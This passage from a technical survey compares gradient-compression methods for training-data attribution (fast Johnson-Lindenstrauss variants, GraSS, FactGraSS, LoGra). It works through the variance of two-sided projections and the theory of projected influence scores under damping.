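\text{QK}(x) &= \sqrt{p/k}\; (Q_1 \otimes \dots \otimes Q_K)\, x
\end{aligned}$$

Here $R_k$ keeps the first $k$ entries, $H'$ and $H''$ are Hadamard transforms with shuffled rows or columns, and each $Q_i$ consists of rows from a small random orthogonal matrix. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another to form a larger matrix.

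FJL and FFD read entries from scattered memory locations, which is extremely slow on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A Hadamard matrix of size $AB$ is the Kronecker product of two smaller Hadamard matrices of sizes $A$ and $B$, so Schioppa shuffles only within these factors. This takes $A + B$ lookups instead of $AB$ and leaves mostly small matrix multiplications, which accelerators do well.

The table gives the smallest power of two that reached each correlation with exact dot products on GPT-2, followed by the time per gradient and peak GPU memory.

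| | $k$ for 0.95 | $k$ for 0.99 | V100 GPU | TPUv2 | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJL | 1,024 | 8,192 | 123 ms | 8,997 ms | 6.9 GB |
| FFD | 1,024 | 16,384 | 197 ms | 8,694 ms | 4.1 GB |
| AFFD | 1,024 | 8,192 | 205 ms | 134 ms | 3.2 GB |
| AFJL | 4,096 | 32,768 | 116 ms | 89 ms | 2.9 GB |
| QK | 16,384 | 131,072 | 82 ms | 64 ms | 1.7 GB |

On the TPU, AFFD was about 65 times faster than FFD, and AFJL about 100 times faster than FJL. On the GPU, the same changes saved memory but hardly any time. Replacing the Hadamard transform with a fast Fourier transform saved more time on the GPU, cutting AFFD to 104 ms. AFFD's running time also stayed nearly constant as $k$ grew, at about 0.21 seconds for both 4,096 and 262,144 outputs, while the time for TRAK's dense matrix grew more than fortyfold over the same range.

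AFJL needs four times as many outputs as AFFD at these targets, probably because it uses normally distributed random numbers. It multiplies each kept entry's contribution to a dot product by the square of one of these numbers, which triples the variance for unrelated gradients. AFFD's second Hadamard transform averages out this effect.

QK needs 16 times as many outputs as AFFD. QK's guarantee depends on the number of rows in each small factor, not on their product $k$, and the permitted error must be split among the factors. For an index of a million examples with a correlation of 0.99, QK would save about 34 GPU-hours over plain AFFD, or 6 hours over the Fourier version. But the index would grow by about 490 GB at four bytes per number, or by less with one-bit storage like that of Heo and colleagues.

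### GraSS: a mask followed by a sparse transform

GraSS (Hu et al., NeurIPS 2025) combines the two methods that need the least computation. It first applies a mask to reduce the gradient from $p$ to $k'$ entries, then a sparse transform with $s = 1$ to reduce those to $k$. The computation is proportional to $k'$, which the user can set anywhere between $k$ and $p$.

The sparse transform runs inefficiently on a GPU because thousands of threads add to the same few outputs and have to wait for one another. Hu and colleagues wrote a custom kernel (a low-level GPU program) that divides the input among the threads so that they conflict less often. Ordinary matrix multiplication is still faster for very small projections.

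The mask can be random or learned. To learn one, Hu and colleagues give each parameter a score $S_j$ and multiply its gradient entry by $\sigma(S_j)$, a number between 0 and 1 (here $\sigma$ is the logistic function). Writing $\hat g = \sigma(S) \odot g$ for the weighted gradient, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\operatorname{corr}\big((g_i^\top g_q)_{i=1}^N,\; (\hat g_i^\top \hat g_q)_{i=1}^N\big)\Big] - \mu \lVert \sigma(S)\rVert_1 .$$

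The first term rewards agreement with the full dot products, averaged over queries, and the penalty $\mu$ pushes most weights towards zero. The final mask keeps the $k$ highest-scoring coordinates. The target is the plain dot product, so the mask may discard directions that matter only after multiplication by an inverse curvature matrix.

They tested these methods with TRAK on three small models. The table gives the linear datamodeling score at $k = 8{,}192$ and the total compression time in seconds.

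| | Digit classifier, 0.11 million parameters | ResNet9 image model, 4.8 million | Music Transformer, 13.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.432 (0.15 s) | 0.424 (0.13 s) | 0.147 (0.52 s) |
| Learned mask | 0.437 (0.15 s) | 0.429 (0.11 s) | 0.159 (0.43 s) |
| Sparse transform | 0.436 (0.48 s) | 0.475 (17.5 s) | 0.386 (21.3 s) |
| GraSS, random mask | – | 0.455 (0.40 s) | 0.341 (2.7 s) |
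| GraSS, learned mask | – | 0.458 (0.29 s) | 0.339 (2.7 s) |
| TRAK's projection | 0.435 (2.4 s) | 0.475 (81.9 s) | 0.401 (270 s) |
| Gaussian matrix | 0.435 (10.8 s) | – | – |

The TRAK projection that Hu and colleagues call a fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform appears, from its timings, to have been TRAK's usual dense matrix. On ResNet9, the projection took 31.5 seconds at 2,048 outputs, 48.2 at 4,096 and 81.9 at 8,192. A Hadamard transform would have taken nearly the same time at all three sizes.

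The sparse transform matches dense projection almost exactly on the first two models, as expected from the equal variances, and falls slightly short on the third. Masks do well on the digit classifier, where 8,192 coordinates are 7 per cent of the gradient, but lose more than half of the score on the Music Transformer. A sparse transform with 2,048 outputs scored 0.306 there, twice as high as a random mask with 8,192. This could be because the gradients are concentrated in relatively few coordinates.

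GraSS recovers most of the loss because its mask keeps 524,288 coordinates before the sparse step. Learning the mask helps little. On these models, a learned mask beat a random one by at most 0.015, and on ResNet9 at $k = 4{,}096$ it scored 0.010 lower. The reported times can't include the time spent learning the masks, since learned masks are reported as faster than random ones.

### Gradient sparsity in transformers

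Hu and colleagues motivate the sparse transform partly by the zeros in per-example gradients. ReLU, a common activation function, outputs zero for every negative input and has zero slope there. When a unit's input is negative, the gradient with respect to that input is zero, and so is the row of the weight gradient for the unit's incoming weights. Because the unit outputs zero, the next layer's weight gradient also has a zero column for it. Averaging over a batch removes this pattern because different units are inactive for different examples.

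Summing over the tokens of a passage also removes zeros from the gradient, even with ReLU. A row stays zero only if its unit is off at every token. If each token activated a random 5 per cent of the units, 20 tokens would activate 64 per cent of them and 512 tokens practically all. Real tokens activate overlapping sets of units, so the zeros disappear more slowly.

Many transformers don't use ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, and Llama uses SiLU. Hu and colleagues write that the sparsity extends to many other activation functions, but this can't mean exact zeros for GELU or SiLU, which give small but nonzero values for almost every negative input. A sparse transform still has to read those values unless the program drops them, which introduces error.

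If the output layer doesn't share the input embedding table, the table's gradient is exactly zero for tokens absent from the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, that table holds only about 6 per cent of the parameters, so for such models the savings have to come from the mask and from using one nonzero per column of the projection matrix.

### FactGraSS for linear layers

Applying GraSS directly to a linear layer requires the full weight gradient. LoGra avoids forming it by projecting the layer's inputs and output gradients separately, but those projections are so small that sparse matrices slow them down. In a test on GPT-2 small, LoGra took 22 seconds with Gaussian matrices and 137 seconds with sparse ones. Hu and colleagues therefore designed a version called FactGraSS, which changes the order of the steps:

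1. Keep $k'$ of the layer's input activations and $k'$ of its output gradients, the same ones for every token and example.
2. Multiply the two short vectors at each token and add up the outer products. The result is an exact $k' \times k'$ block of the weight gradient.
3. Reduce that block to $k$ numbers with a sparse transform.

The experiments set $k' = 2\sqrt{k}$, so for $k = 4{,}096$ the mask keeps 128 inputs and 128 outputs. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 of each, this discards 99.9 per cent of the gradient's entries. FactGraSS then needs about 16,000 multiply-adds per token, compared with about 530,000 for LoGra.

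On GPT-2 small, with influence scores that use a separate curvature matrix for each layer, the datamodeling scores were:

| Numbers kept per layer | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | Time at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask only | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 | 5.6 s |
| Learned mask only | 0.100 | 0.162 | 0.227 | 5.8 s |
| FactGraSS, random mask | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 | 6.3 s |
| FactGraSS, learned mask | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 6.3 s |
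| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |

FactGraSS stays within 0.01 of LoGra at every size and compresses 3.5 times as fast at the largest size. But at 4,096 numbers per layer, a random mask alone does just as well, so the sparse step helps only in smaller indexes. Masks may do better here than on the Music Transformer because they keep a block from every layer, but Hu and colleagues say there is no theoretical explanation for why masks work.

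On Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues indexed a billion tokens of web text with one H200 GPU. At 4,096 numbers per layer, FactGraSS processed 8,681 tokens per second and LoGra 7,367, including the forward and backward passes and writing to disk. This 18 per cent gain shortens the indexing pass from about 38 hours to 32. Hu and colleagues describe FactGraSS as up to 165 per cent faster than LoGra, but that figure covers only the compression step. Their measurements of that step give 175 per cent, with 73,811 tokens per second against 26,863.

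There is much less evidence for accuracy at this scale. For the prompt "To improve data privacy", Hu and colleagues removed outliers such as error messages and chose the most relevant text from the top ten, a passage about jailed journalists that mentioned the privacy policies of news websites. One hand-picked match can't show whether a block containing a thousandth of each layer's gradient ranks a million passages as well as LoGra does.

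## Two-sided projection of linear-layer gradients

Projecting a linear layer's inputs and output gradients separately compresses the layer's gradient without forming it. LoGra and FactGraSS both do this, and FactGraSS uses masks for the two small projections. The method saves a lot of arithmetic, but its scores can be much noisier than those from a dense projection of the same size.

### Two small projections make one large one

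The gradient of a linear layer is a sum of outer products, $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$, with one input activation $a_t$ and one output gradient $\delta_t$ per token. Take a random matrix $P_i$ with $k_i$ rows for the activations and an independent random matrix $P_o$ with $k_o$ rows for the output gradients. Multiplying the full gradient by both gives

$$P_o \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t a_t^\top\Big) P_i^\top = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_o \delta_t)(P_i a_t)^\top .$$

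The right-hand side multiplies only short vectors. The program projects each token's two vectors, takes the outer product of the results, and sums these products over tokens, which gives a matrix with $k = k_i k_o$ entries.

As a check, let $a = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, and project each to a single number with $P_i = (1, 1)$ and $P_o = (1, -1)$. The projections are 3 and 4, and their product is 12. The full gradient has rows $(3, 6)$ and $(-1, -2)$. Subtracting the second row from the first gives $(4, 8)$, whose entries also sum to 12.

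The result is still a linear projection of the whole gradient. If $\text{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector, then

$$\text{vec}(P_o\, G\, P_i^\top) = (P_i \otimes P_o)\,\text{vec}(G) .$$

Each row of $P_i \otimes P_o$ is the Kronecker product of one row of $P_i$ and one row of $P_o$. With 64 rows in each matrix, 128 random rows generate all 4,096 rows of the product, so those 4,096 rows can't all be statistically independent.

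The projected dot product is nevertheless unbiased. For two one-token gradients, it equals $(P_i a)^\top (P_i a')$ times $(P_o \delta)^\top (P_o \delta')$. Each factor is correct on average, and because the two matrices are independent, so is the product. Using the same matrix on both sides of a square layer would correlate the two errors and bias the score. Liu and colleagues avoid this in dattri-LLM by deriving separate seeds for the two sides from each layer's seed.

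### The early version in TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues described the method in 2020 for a fully connected layer with a single input vector per example. They give each side's projection matrix $\sqrt{k}$ rows, which reduces the computation for a layer with $n_i$ inputs and $n_o$ outputs from the order of $n_i n_o k$ to $(n_i + n_o)\sqrt{k}$.

They also considered storing the two projected vectors without multiplying them. That takes only $2\sqrt{k}$ numbers, but a nearest-neighbour library requires each example to be a single vector whose dot product with the query is the score. The saving also disappears for long passages, because each token has its own pair of vectors.

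### LoGra's added layer

Choe and colleagues extended the method to sequences and implemented it by adding a small path beside each linear layer:

$$z_t = W a_t + P_o^\top B\, P_i\, a_t .$$

$B$ is a $k_o \times k_i$ matrix of zeros, so the added path outputs zero. It changes neither the model's predictions nor the derivatives that flow back to earlier layers. But its own gradient isn't zero. If $B$ changes by a small matrix $dB$, the loss changes by $\sum_t \delta_t^\top P_o^\top\, dB\, P_i\, a_t$, so

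$$\nabla_B L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_o\delta_t)(P_i a_t)^\top ,$$

which is exactly the projected gradient. The framework's automatic differentiation computes it, and the program only has to separate the examples for a tiny matrix. The design resembles LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds two thin matrices beside a layer and trains them. LoGra trains none of its added matrices, and $B$ stays at zero.

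The added path can also carry a real correction to the model. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) prunes the language model Qwen3-4B and repairs some of the damage with a low-rank matrix. It widens the added path to hold both the repair and the random directions, then reads only the 64-by-64 block for the random directions. The paper describes 64 dimensions per side as LoGra's default. It uses the unpruned model's LoGra scores as its reference, so its results don't measure errors from the projection.

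### One layer in numbers

Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a passage of 512 tokens, and 64 dimensions per side.

| | Dense projection | Two-sided projection |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the projection matrices | 68.7 billion | 0.52 million |
| Multiply-adds to form the gradient | 8.6 billion | none |
| Multiply-adds to project | 68.7 billion | 0.27 billion |
| Numbers stored | 4,096 | 4,096 |

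The layer's forward and backward computation takes about 17.2 billion multiply-adds, excluding the weight gradient, and two-sided projection adds 1.6 per cent to that. LoGra's added path takes about twice as many multiply-adds as the projection alone, because it also multiplies by the zeros in $B$ and expands the result back to full width. Hooks that project the recorded vectors directly avoid this extra work. At two bytes per number, the projected gradient takes 8 kB to store, compared with 34 MB for the full gradient.

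Choe and colleagues estimate that all the projection matrices for an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for dense ones.

### The statistical price

The variance of a two-sided projection is easiest to derive for two one-token gradients, $\delta a^\top$ and $\delta' a'^\top$, whose vectors all have length 1. Let $\alpha = a^\top a'$ and $\beta = \delta^\top \delta'$, so the true dot product is $\alpha\beta$. The estimate is a product $XY$, where $X$ is the dot product of the projected activations and $Y$ that of the projected output gradients. For Gaussian matrices, $X$ has mean $\alpha$ and variance $(1+\alpha^2)/k_i$, and $Y$ has mean $\beta$ and variance $(1+\beta^2)/k_o$. Because $X$ and $Y$ are independent, $\mathbb{E}[X^2Y^2] = \mathbb{E}[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, and therefore

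$$\operatorname{Var}(XY) = \Big(\alpha^2 + \frac{1+\alpha^2}{k_i}\Big)\Big(\beta^2 + \frac{1+\beta^2}{k_o}\Big) - \alpha^2\beta^2 .$$

A dense Gaussian projection to the same number of coordinates has variance $(1+\alpha^2\beta^2)/(k_i k_o)$.

For a gradient compared with itself, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and the two-sided variance is

$$\Big(1+\frac{2}{k_i}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{2}{k_o}\Big) - 1 = \frac{4}{k_i k_o} + \frac{2}{k_i} + \frac{2}{k_o} ,$$

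compared with $2/(k_i k_o)$ for the dense projection. With 64 dimensions per side the standard errors are 0.25 and 0.022. If both pairs of vectors are orthogonal, the two variances are the same, $1/(k_i k_o)$.

| Activation cosine | Output-gradient cosine | True score | Standard error, two-sided (64 × 64) | Standard error, dense (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.252 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.016 |
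| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

An even split between the two sides is best for a gradient compared with itself, because it minimizes $2/k_i + 2/k_o$ for a given product $k_i k_o$. Pruthi and colleagues stored 1,472 numbers per gradient in their ImageNet demonstration. The most even way to split 1,472 is 32 by 46, which gives a standard error of 0.33.

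### When only one side matches

A match on just one side causes the most trouble in a search, because the true score is zero but the error is eight times that of a dense projection. If two examples have identical activations but unrelated output gradients, their projected activations are also identical, and $X$ is the squared length of one short vector. Only the 64 projected output-gradient numbers then distinguish the examples, so the score is about as noisy as a dense projection to 64 numbers.

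Such matches are common in language models. In a Llama model, the input to the first attention layer depends only on the current token, so every occurrence of "the" has the same activation there. If 10,000 one-token gradients shared the query's activation but had unrelated output gradients, about 90 would score above 0.3 with 64 dimensions per side, and none would with a dense projection to 4,096 dimensions.

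Dividing by the lengths of the projected gradients makes the score of a gradient with itself exactly 1, but the standard error for a one-sided match stays at about $1/\sqrt{64}$.

Even when neither side matches, and the two projections' errors have equal variance, the two-sided projection produces larger extreme errors. Its error is a product of two normal variables, which has heavier tails than the dense projection's roughly normal error. Among a million unrelated one-token gradients, the largest chance score is about 12 standard deviations (0.19) with the two-sided projection and about 5 (0.08) with a dense one.

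### Many tokens and many layers

Real passages have many tokens, which reduces the error. Any gradient matrix $G$ is a sum of outer products of orthogonal unit vectors, weighted by its singular values $\sigma_j$. Scale $G$ so that $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 = 1$ and let $s = \sum_j \sigma_j^4$. Applying the two projections one after the other gives the variance of its projected squared length:

$$2s\Big(\frac{1}{k_i} + \frac{1}{k_o}\Big) + \frac{2(1+s)}{k_i k_o} .$$

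For a single outer product, $s = 1$, which gives the earlier result. For $r$ equally large outer products, $s = 1/r$, and the variance approaches that of a dense projection as $r$ grows. With 64 dimensions per side, the standard error falls from 0.25 for one outer product to 0.08 for ten equally large ones and 0.025 for 512. The error probably falls less for actual passages than their token counts suggest, because a few outer products often account for most of a layer's gradient. Li and colleagues rely on this concentration to compress gradients further.

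Summing over many layers also reduces the error, provided each layer has its own random matrices. If $L$ layers contribute equally, the standard error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{L}$. This may explain why small projections did well in some tests by Yu and colleagues. They used 16 dimensions per side, which gives a standard error of 0.52 for a one-token gradient in a single matrix, but only 0.023 over their 496 adapter matrices.

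Reducing the error within one layer takes far more storage with two-sided projection than with a dense projection. For a one-token gradient, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 400 dimensions per side, or 160,000 stored numbers, compared with 200 for a dense projection. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many numbers, compared with four times as many for a dense projection. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* finds the same growth in its bound for influence scores with damping.

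Much of this penalty comes from keeping the full grid of products formed by multiplying every projected activation entry by every projected output-gradient entry. In *Faster Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms via Kronecker Products*, Jin, Kolda and Ward (2019) adapt the fast transform to vectors with this product structure. Their method mixes each factor separately, then samples entries at random from all possible products. They prove that this greatly reduces computation with only a small loss of accuracy. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings with Kronecker Structure* (2021) improves and generalizes such guarantees.

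For a one-token gradient compared with itself, this sampling method has a variance of at most about $8/k$, so 4,096 numbers would give a standard error of 0.044 instead of 0.25. The method would compute as many products per token as LoGra, but it would have to gather scattered pairs of entries, which GPUs do much more slowly than the ordinary matrix multiplication LoGra uses.

### LoGra's accuracy

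Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on three models small enough to retrain many times: a three-layer network for FMNIST (pictures of clothing), a ResNet-9 image classifier for CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. They projected each side to 128 dimensions, which gives 16,384 numbers per layer. For the linear datamodeling score, they drew 100 half-size subsets of the training data and trained 5 to 20 models on each.

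They also deleted the highest-ranked training examples and retrained. On the image tasks, they did this separately for each of 100 correctly classified test images and counted how many the retrained models misclassified, averaging over three seeds. On WikiText, they measured the perplexity of 50 test passages.

LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than gradient dot products, TRAK and a method that compares the model's internal representations. TRAK was not tested on WikiText because it had no public implementation for language modelling. Choe and colleagues suggest that LoGra did well because it can use a larger projection than TRAK and because it computes the curvature of the projected gradients directly, without the Kronecker approximation in EK-FAC.

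How close LoGra comes to EK-FAC depends on the size of the projection. In the GPT-2 tests of Li and colleagues, EK-FAC had a datamodeling score of 0.394:

| Dimensions per side, 768-by-768 layer | Index size | LoGra's score | Share of EK-FAC's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 575 GiB | 0.312 | 79% |
| 48 | 144 GiB | 0.214 | 54% |
| 24 | 36 GiB | 0.137 | 35% |

Choe and colleagues reduced the projection to 64 dimensions per side for their large language models to save disk space. This keeps a quarter as many numbers per layer as in their accuracy tests, even though these models have wider layers, so those tests don't establish how accurate their scores are at large scale.

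They checked the large-scale results by reading the top-ranked passages. Outliers with very large gradients often received high raw influence scores, so they normalized each score by the training passage's influence on itself. For an answer by Llama-3-8B about a dream-manipulation product, the top match was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. The results for Pythia-1.4B were much worse. For an answer about American healthcare that ended in a nonsensical URL, the top matches included a passage about a racing driver's heart transplant and two blocks of web data full of image URLs.

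Choe and colleagues suspect that the web address dominated the query gradient. They add that their billion-token sample may have lacked relevant text, and that useful training examples need not look similar to the query to a human reader. Projection noise could also have contributed, although the same projection size gave plausible results for Llama. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with uncompressed scores for the same queries.

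### Random directions or principal components

Choe and colleagues also tried using principal components as the rows of $P_i$ and $P_o$ instead of random vectors. They compute the average of $a a^\top$ over the layer's inputs and the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ over its output gradients, then use the eigenvectors of each with the largest eigenvalues as the rows of the corresponding matrix.

Their argument for this choice starts from damping. Let $\lambda_j$ be the curvature along eigenvector $j$ of the Hessian, and divide each gradient's component in that direction by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ to get $c_j$. The influence score is then

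$$\sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda}\; c_{i,j}\; c_{q,j} ,$$

where typical values of $c_j$ are about 1 in every direction. Damping already suppresses directions whose curvature is far below $\lambda$, so discarding them should do little harm.

However, this argument doesn't justify keeping as few directions as LoGra does. Suppose the eigenvalues on both sides of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and $\lambda$ is a tenth of the mean curvature, the level Choe and colleagues use. About 6.5 million directions then have curvature above $\lambda$, and LoGra keeps 4,096 of them. These are not the 4,096 directions with the highest curvature. The grid includes the pair formed by the 64th component on each side, with curvature 1/4,096, but omits the pair formed by the 1st and the 65th, whose curvature is 63 times higher. Real eigenvalues may fall faster, which would make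 the omitted directions less important.

A random projection adds noise to every score, but the scores are right on average. Projecting onto principal components instead discards whatever part of a query gradient lies outside the chosen directions, and a query about something rare in the training data may depend on that part.

Principal components beat random directions on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues attribute the GPT-2 result to their implementation, which used a curvature formula for simple networks that apply each weight once per example, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every token. They therefore chose random directions for their large language models.

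A later test also favours random directions, though only slightly. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, compared the two options in LogIX on a small transformer, with eight dimensions per side and five separately trained models:

| | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.588 | 0.579 |
| With curvature, default damping | 0.633 | 0.593 |
| With curvature, tuned damping | 0.639 | 0.629 |

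After tuning, random directions led by 0.0099 in datamodeling score, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.0053 to 0.0145. Tuning the damping removed about three-quarters of the original gap, so a comparison at a fixed damping can greatly exaggerate the advantage of random directions. This result and the one on GPT-2 come from software by Choe and colleagues, so a flaw in how it handles transformers could explain both.

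Computing time is a stronger argument for random directions. Principal components require an extra pass through the data to measure the covariances before the program can project any gradients. When Nautiyal recorded gradients while fine-tuning Pythia-1B, LogIX added 10.7 per cent to the training time with random directions and 147.9 per cent with principal components. LogIX nevertheless uses principal components by default.

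These results don't rule out fitted directions for language models. Heo and colleagues fit directions to the layer's whole gradient instead of to each side separately. On GPT-2 and the OLMo 2 models, their method outperformed LoGra at the same storage size, whichever of the two kinds of directions LoGra used.

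## Projection combined with an inverse curvature matrix

An influence score from a stored index involves the inverse of a projected curvature matrix, which the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't cover. The usual argument for applying the lemma anyway has three steps:

1. A random projection approximately preserves distances between gradients, and therefore their dot products.
2. An influence score depends only on gradients: those of the query and the training example, and those that make up the curvature matrix.
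3. Therefore, the projection approximately preserves influence scores.

*Under the Influence* (2026) still justifies its projected scores in roughly this way. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix can turn a tiny error in a gradient into a large error in the score. Hu and colleagues concede in the GraSS paper that the lemma doesn't fully justify the method.

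### A two-dimensional counterexample

Suppose that a training set has two examples, with gradients $A = (1, 0.01)$ and $B = (2, -0.01)$. Their curvature matrix is

$$H = \tfrac12\left(AA^\top + BB^\top\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -0.005 \\ -0.005 & 0.0001 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now project by keeping only the first coordinate. The distance between $A$ and $B$ changes from 1.0002 to 1, and the lengths of the two gradients change even less. For a query whose gradient equals $A$, the influence scores are:

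| | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, no damping | 2 | 0 |
| Projected gradients, no damping | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Full gradients, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Projected gradients, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Without damping, the projection reverses the ranking because it discards the second coordinate. That coordinate has so little curvature that the inverse multiplies its contribution to the full score by about 11,000. Damping makes the full and projected scores agree, almost entirely by changing the full score.

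The three-step argument would work if the program multiplied each gradient by $(H+\lambda I)^{-1/2}$ before projecting it. The influence score would then be an ordinary dot product, but that multiplication requires the large matrix that projection is supposed to avoid.

### Without damping, the projection has to reach the rank

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* derives how many coordinates the projected score needs. Let $r$ be the rank of the curvature matrix $H$. The range of $H$ is the set of all vectors $Hx$. When $H$ is built from training gradients, its range contains every weighted sum of those gradients.

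Without damping, the projected score matches the full one for all gradients in the range if and only if $P$ is injective on that range, meaning it maps different vectors to different results. This requires $k \ge r$, and a dense Gaussian matrix of that size is injective there with probability 1. With fewer rows, some nonzero vector in the range projects to zero. Its influence on itself is positive, but its projected score is zero, so no percentage bound on the error can hold for all gradients.

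In a model with far more parameters than training examples, the gradients are usually linearly independent, so $r = N$. An index of a million examples would then need a million coordinates per example, or 4 TB in total at four bytes per coordinate.

Even exact scores would be of little use in that case. If the $N$ gradients are linearly independent and the query is one of the training examples, the undamped score is $N$ for that example and zero for every other example, including near-copies of the query. The scores of 2 and 0 in the counterexample follow this pattern.

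### With damping, the effective dimension matters

Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ be the nonzero eigenvalues of $H$. The effective dimension is

$$d_\lambda = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda} .$$

A direction's weight is close to 1 if its curvature is far above $\lambda$, one half if the two are equal, and close to 0 if its curvature is far below $\lambda$. Choe and colleagues used these weights to argue that damping already suppresses most directions.

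Write $s_\lambda(x, y) = x^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} y$ for the full score and $\hat s_\lambda(x, y)$ for the projected one. If

$$k \ge C\,\frac{d_\lambda + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, all gradients $x$ and $y$ in the range of $H$ satisfy

$$\left|\hat s_\lambda(x,y) - s_\lambda(x,y)\right| \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{s_0(x,x)\; s_0(y,y)} .$$

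For example, suppose the eigenvalues are $1/j^2$ and the damping is 0.0001. Each term in the effective dimension is then $1/(1 + (j/100)^2)$. The sum is about 155 for a rank of 5,000 and approaches a limit of about $100 \cdot \pi/2 - 1/2$, or 157, as the rank grows. Reducing the damping a hundredfold raises this limit to about 1,570.

If the curvature eigenvalues fall more slowly, the rank matters again. With eigenvalues $1/j$ and the same damping of 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 46,000 for a million examples and 92,000 for 100 million.

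The proof writes the gradients as $x = H^{1/2}u$ and $y = H^{1/2}v$. The full score becomes $u^\top H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, and the projected score has the same form with $M = H^{1/2}P^\top P H^{1/2}$ in place of $H$. The remaining task is to show that

$$\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(H+\lambda I) \preceq M + \lambda I \preceq \left(1+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(H+\lambda I) ,$$

where $X \preceq Y$ means that $Y - X$ has no negative eigenvalues. Because the comparison is between damped matrices, $M$ can be badly wrong in a direction with curvature far below $\lambda$. In such a direction, $\lambda$ makes up nearly all of both sides. Random-matrix theory then gives a requirement proportional to $d_\lambda$, whereas preserving $H$ itself would require $k$ proportional to $r$.

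In the worst case, the projection dimension must grow with $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, because for some curvature matrices a smaller Gaussian projection produces errors of order $\varepsilon$. *Bootstrap Error Estimation and Sketch-Size Selection for Sketched Ridge Regression* (2026) notes that similar bounds already existed for ridge regression.

### How strong the guarantee is

The error bound scales with the undamped scores, which can be much larger than the damped scores an index returns. Averaged over the training set, an example's influence on itself is $r$ without damping and $d_\lambda$ with it. With 5,000 independent gradients and an effective dimension of 155, setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows an error of 500, more than three times the damped average. Bringing the bound below that average would require about $161{,}000\,C$ coordinates, far more than the rank of 5,000.

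Typical errors are much smaller. When $k$ is well above $d_\lambda$, a first-order expansion gives the standard error for two unrelated gradients as roughly

$$\frac{\lambda\,\lVert (H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i\rVert\;\lVert (H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q\rVert}{\sqrt{k}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{s_\lambda(g_i,g_i)\,s_\lambda(g_q,g_q)}{k}} .$$

This is the same $1/\sqrt{k}$ behaviour as for plain dot products. The effective dimension therefore indicates when the small inverse becomes reliable, but identifying one example among a million may still take many more coordinates.

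### Queries outside the range

Every training gradient lies in the range of $H$, but a new query's gradient usually has a component $g_\perp$ orthogonal to that range. This component doesn't affect the full score, but a projection can mix it with the rest of the gradient, which adds an error called leakage. For instance, let $H$ have curvature 1 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second. A training gradient $(1, 0)$ has no influence on a query gradient $(0, 1)$. The projection $P = (1, 1)$ maps both to 1, and their score becomes $1/(1+\lambda)$.

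For $m$ queries and $k \ge C\,(r + \ln(m/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, *A Unified Theory* bounds the leakage by

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_\perp\rVert\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{2\lVert H\rVert}{\lambda^2}\right) ,$$

where $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue. Without damping, the last factor becomes 1 divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. This guarantee requires $k$ to grow with the rank even when there is damping, so the saving from the effective dimension is proved only for queries inside the range. The bound is also very loose, since its last factor is about 200 million for a largest eigenvalue of 1 and a damping of 0.0001. The first-order expansion suggests a typical leakage of at most $\lVert g_i\rVert\lVert g_\perp\rVert/(\lambda\sqrt{k})$.

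### Two-sided projections

For a linear layer, the theory assumes that the curvature matrix is a Kronecker product $H = S_i \otimes S_o$, where $S_i$ describes the input activations and $S_o$ the output gradients. A two-sided projection $P_i \otimes P_o$ then preserves undamped scores only if each small projection is injective on the range of its own factor. With damping, the requirements are

$$k_i \ge C\,\frac{d_{\lambda/\lVert S_o\rVert}(S_i) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad k_o \ge C\,\frac{d_{\lambda/\lVert S_i\rVert}(S_o) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

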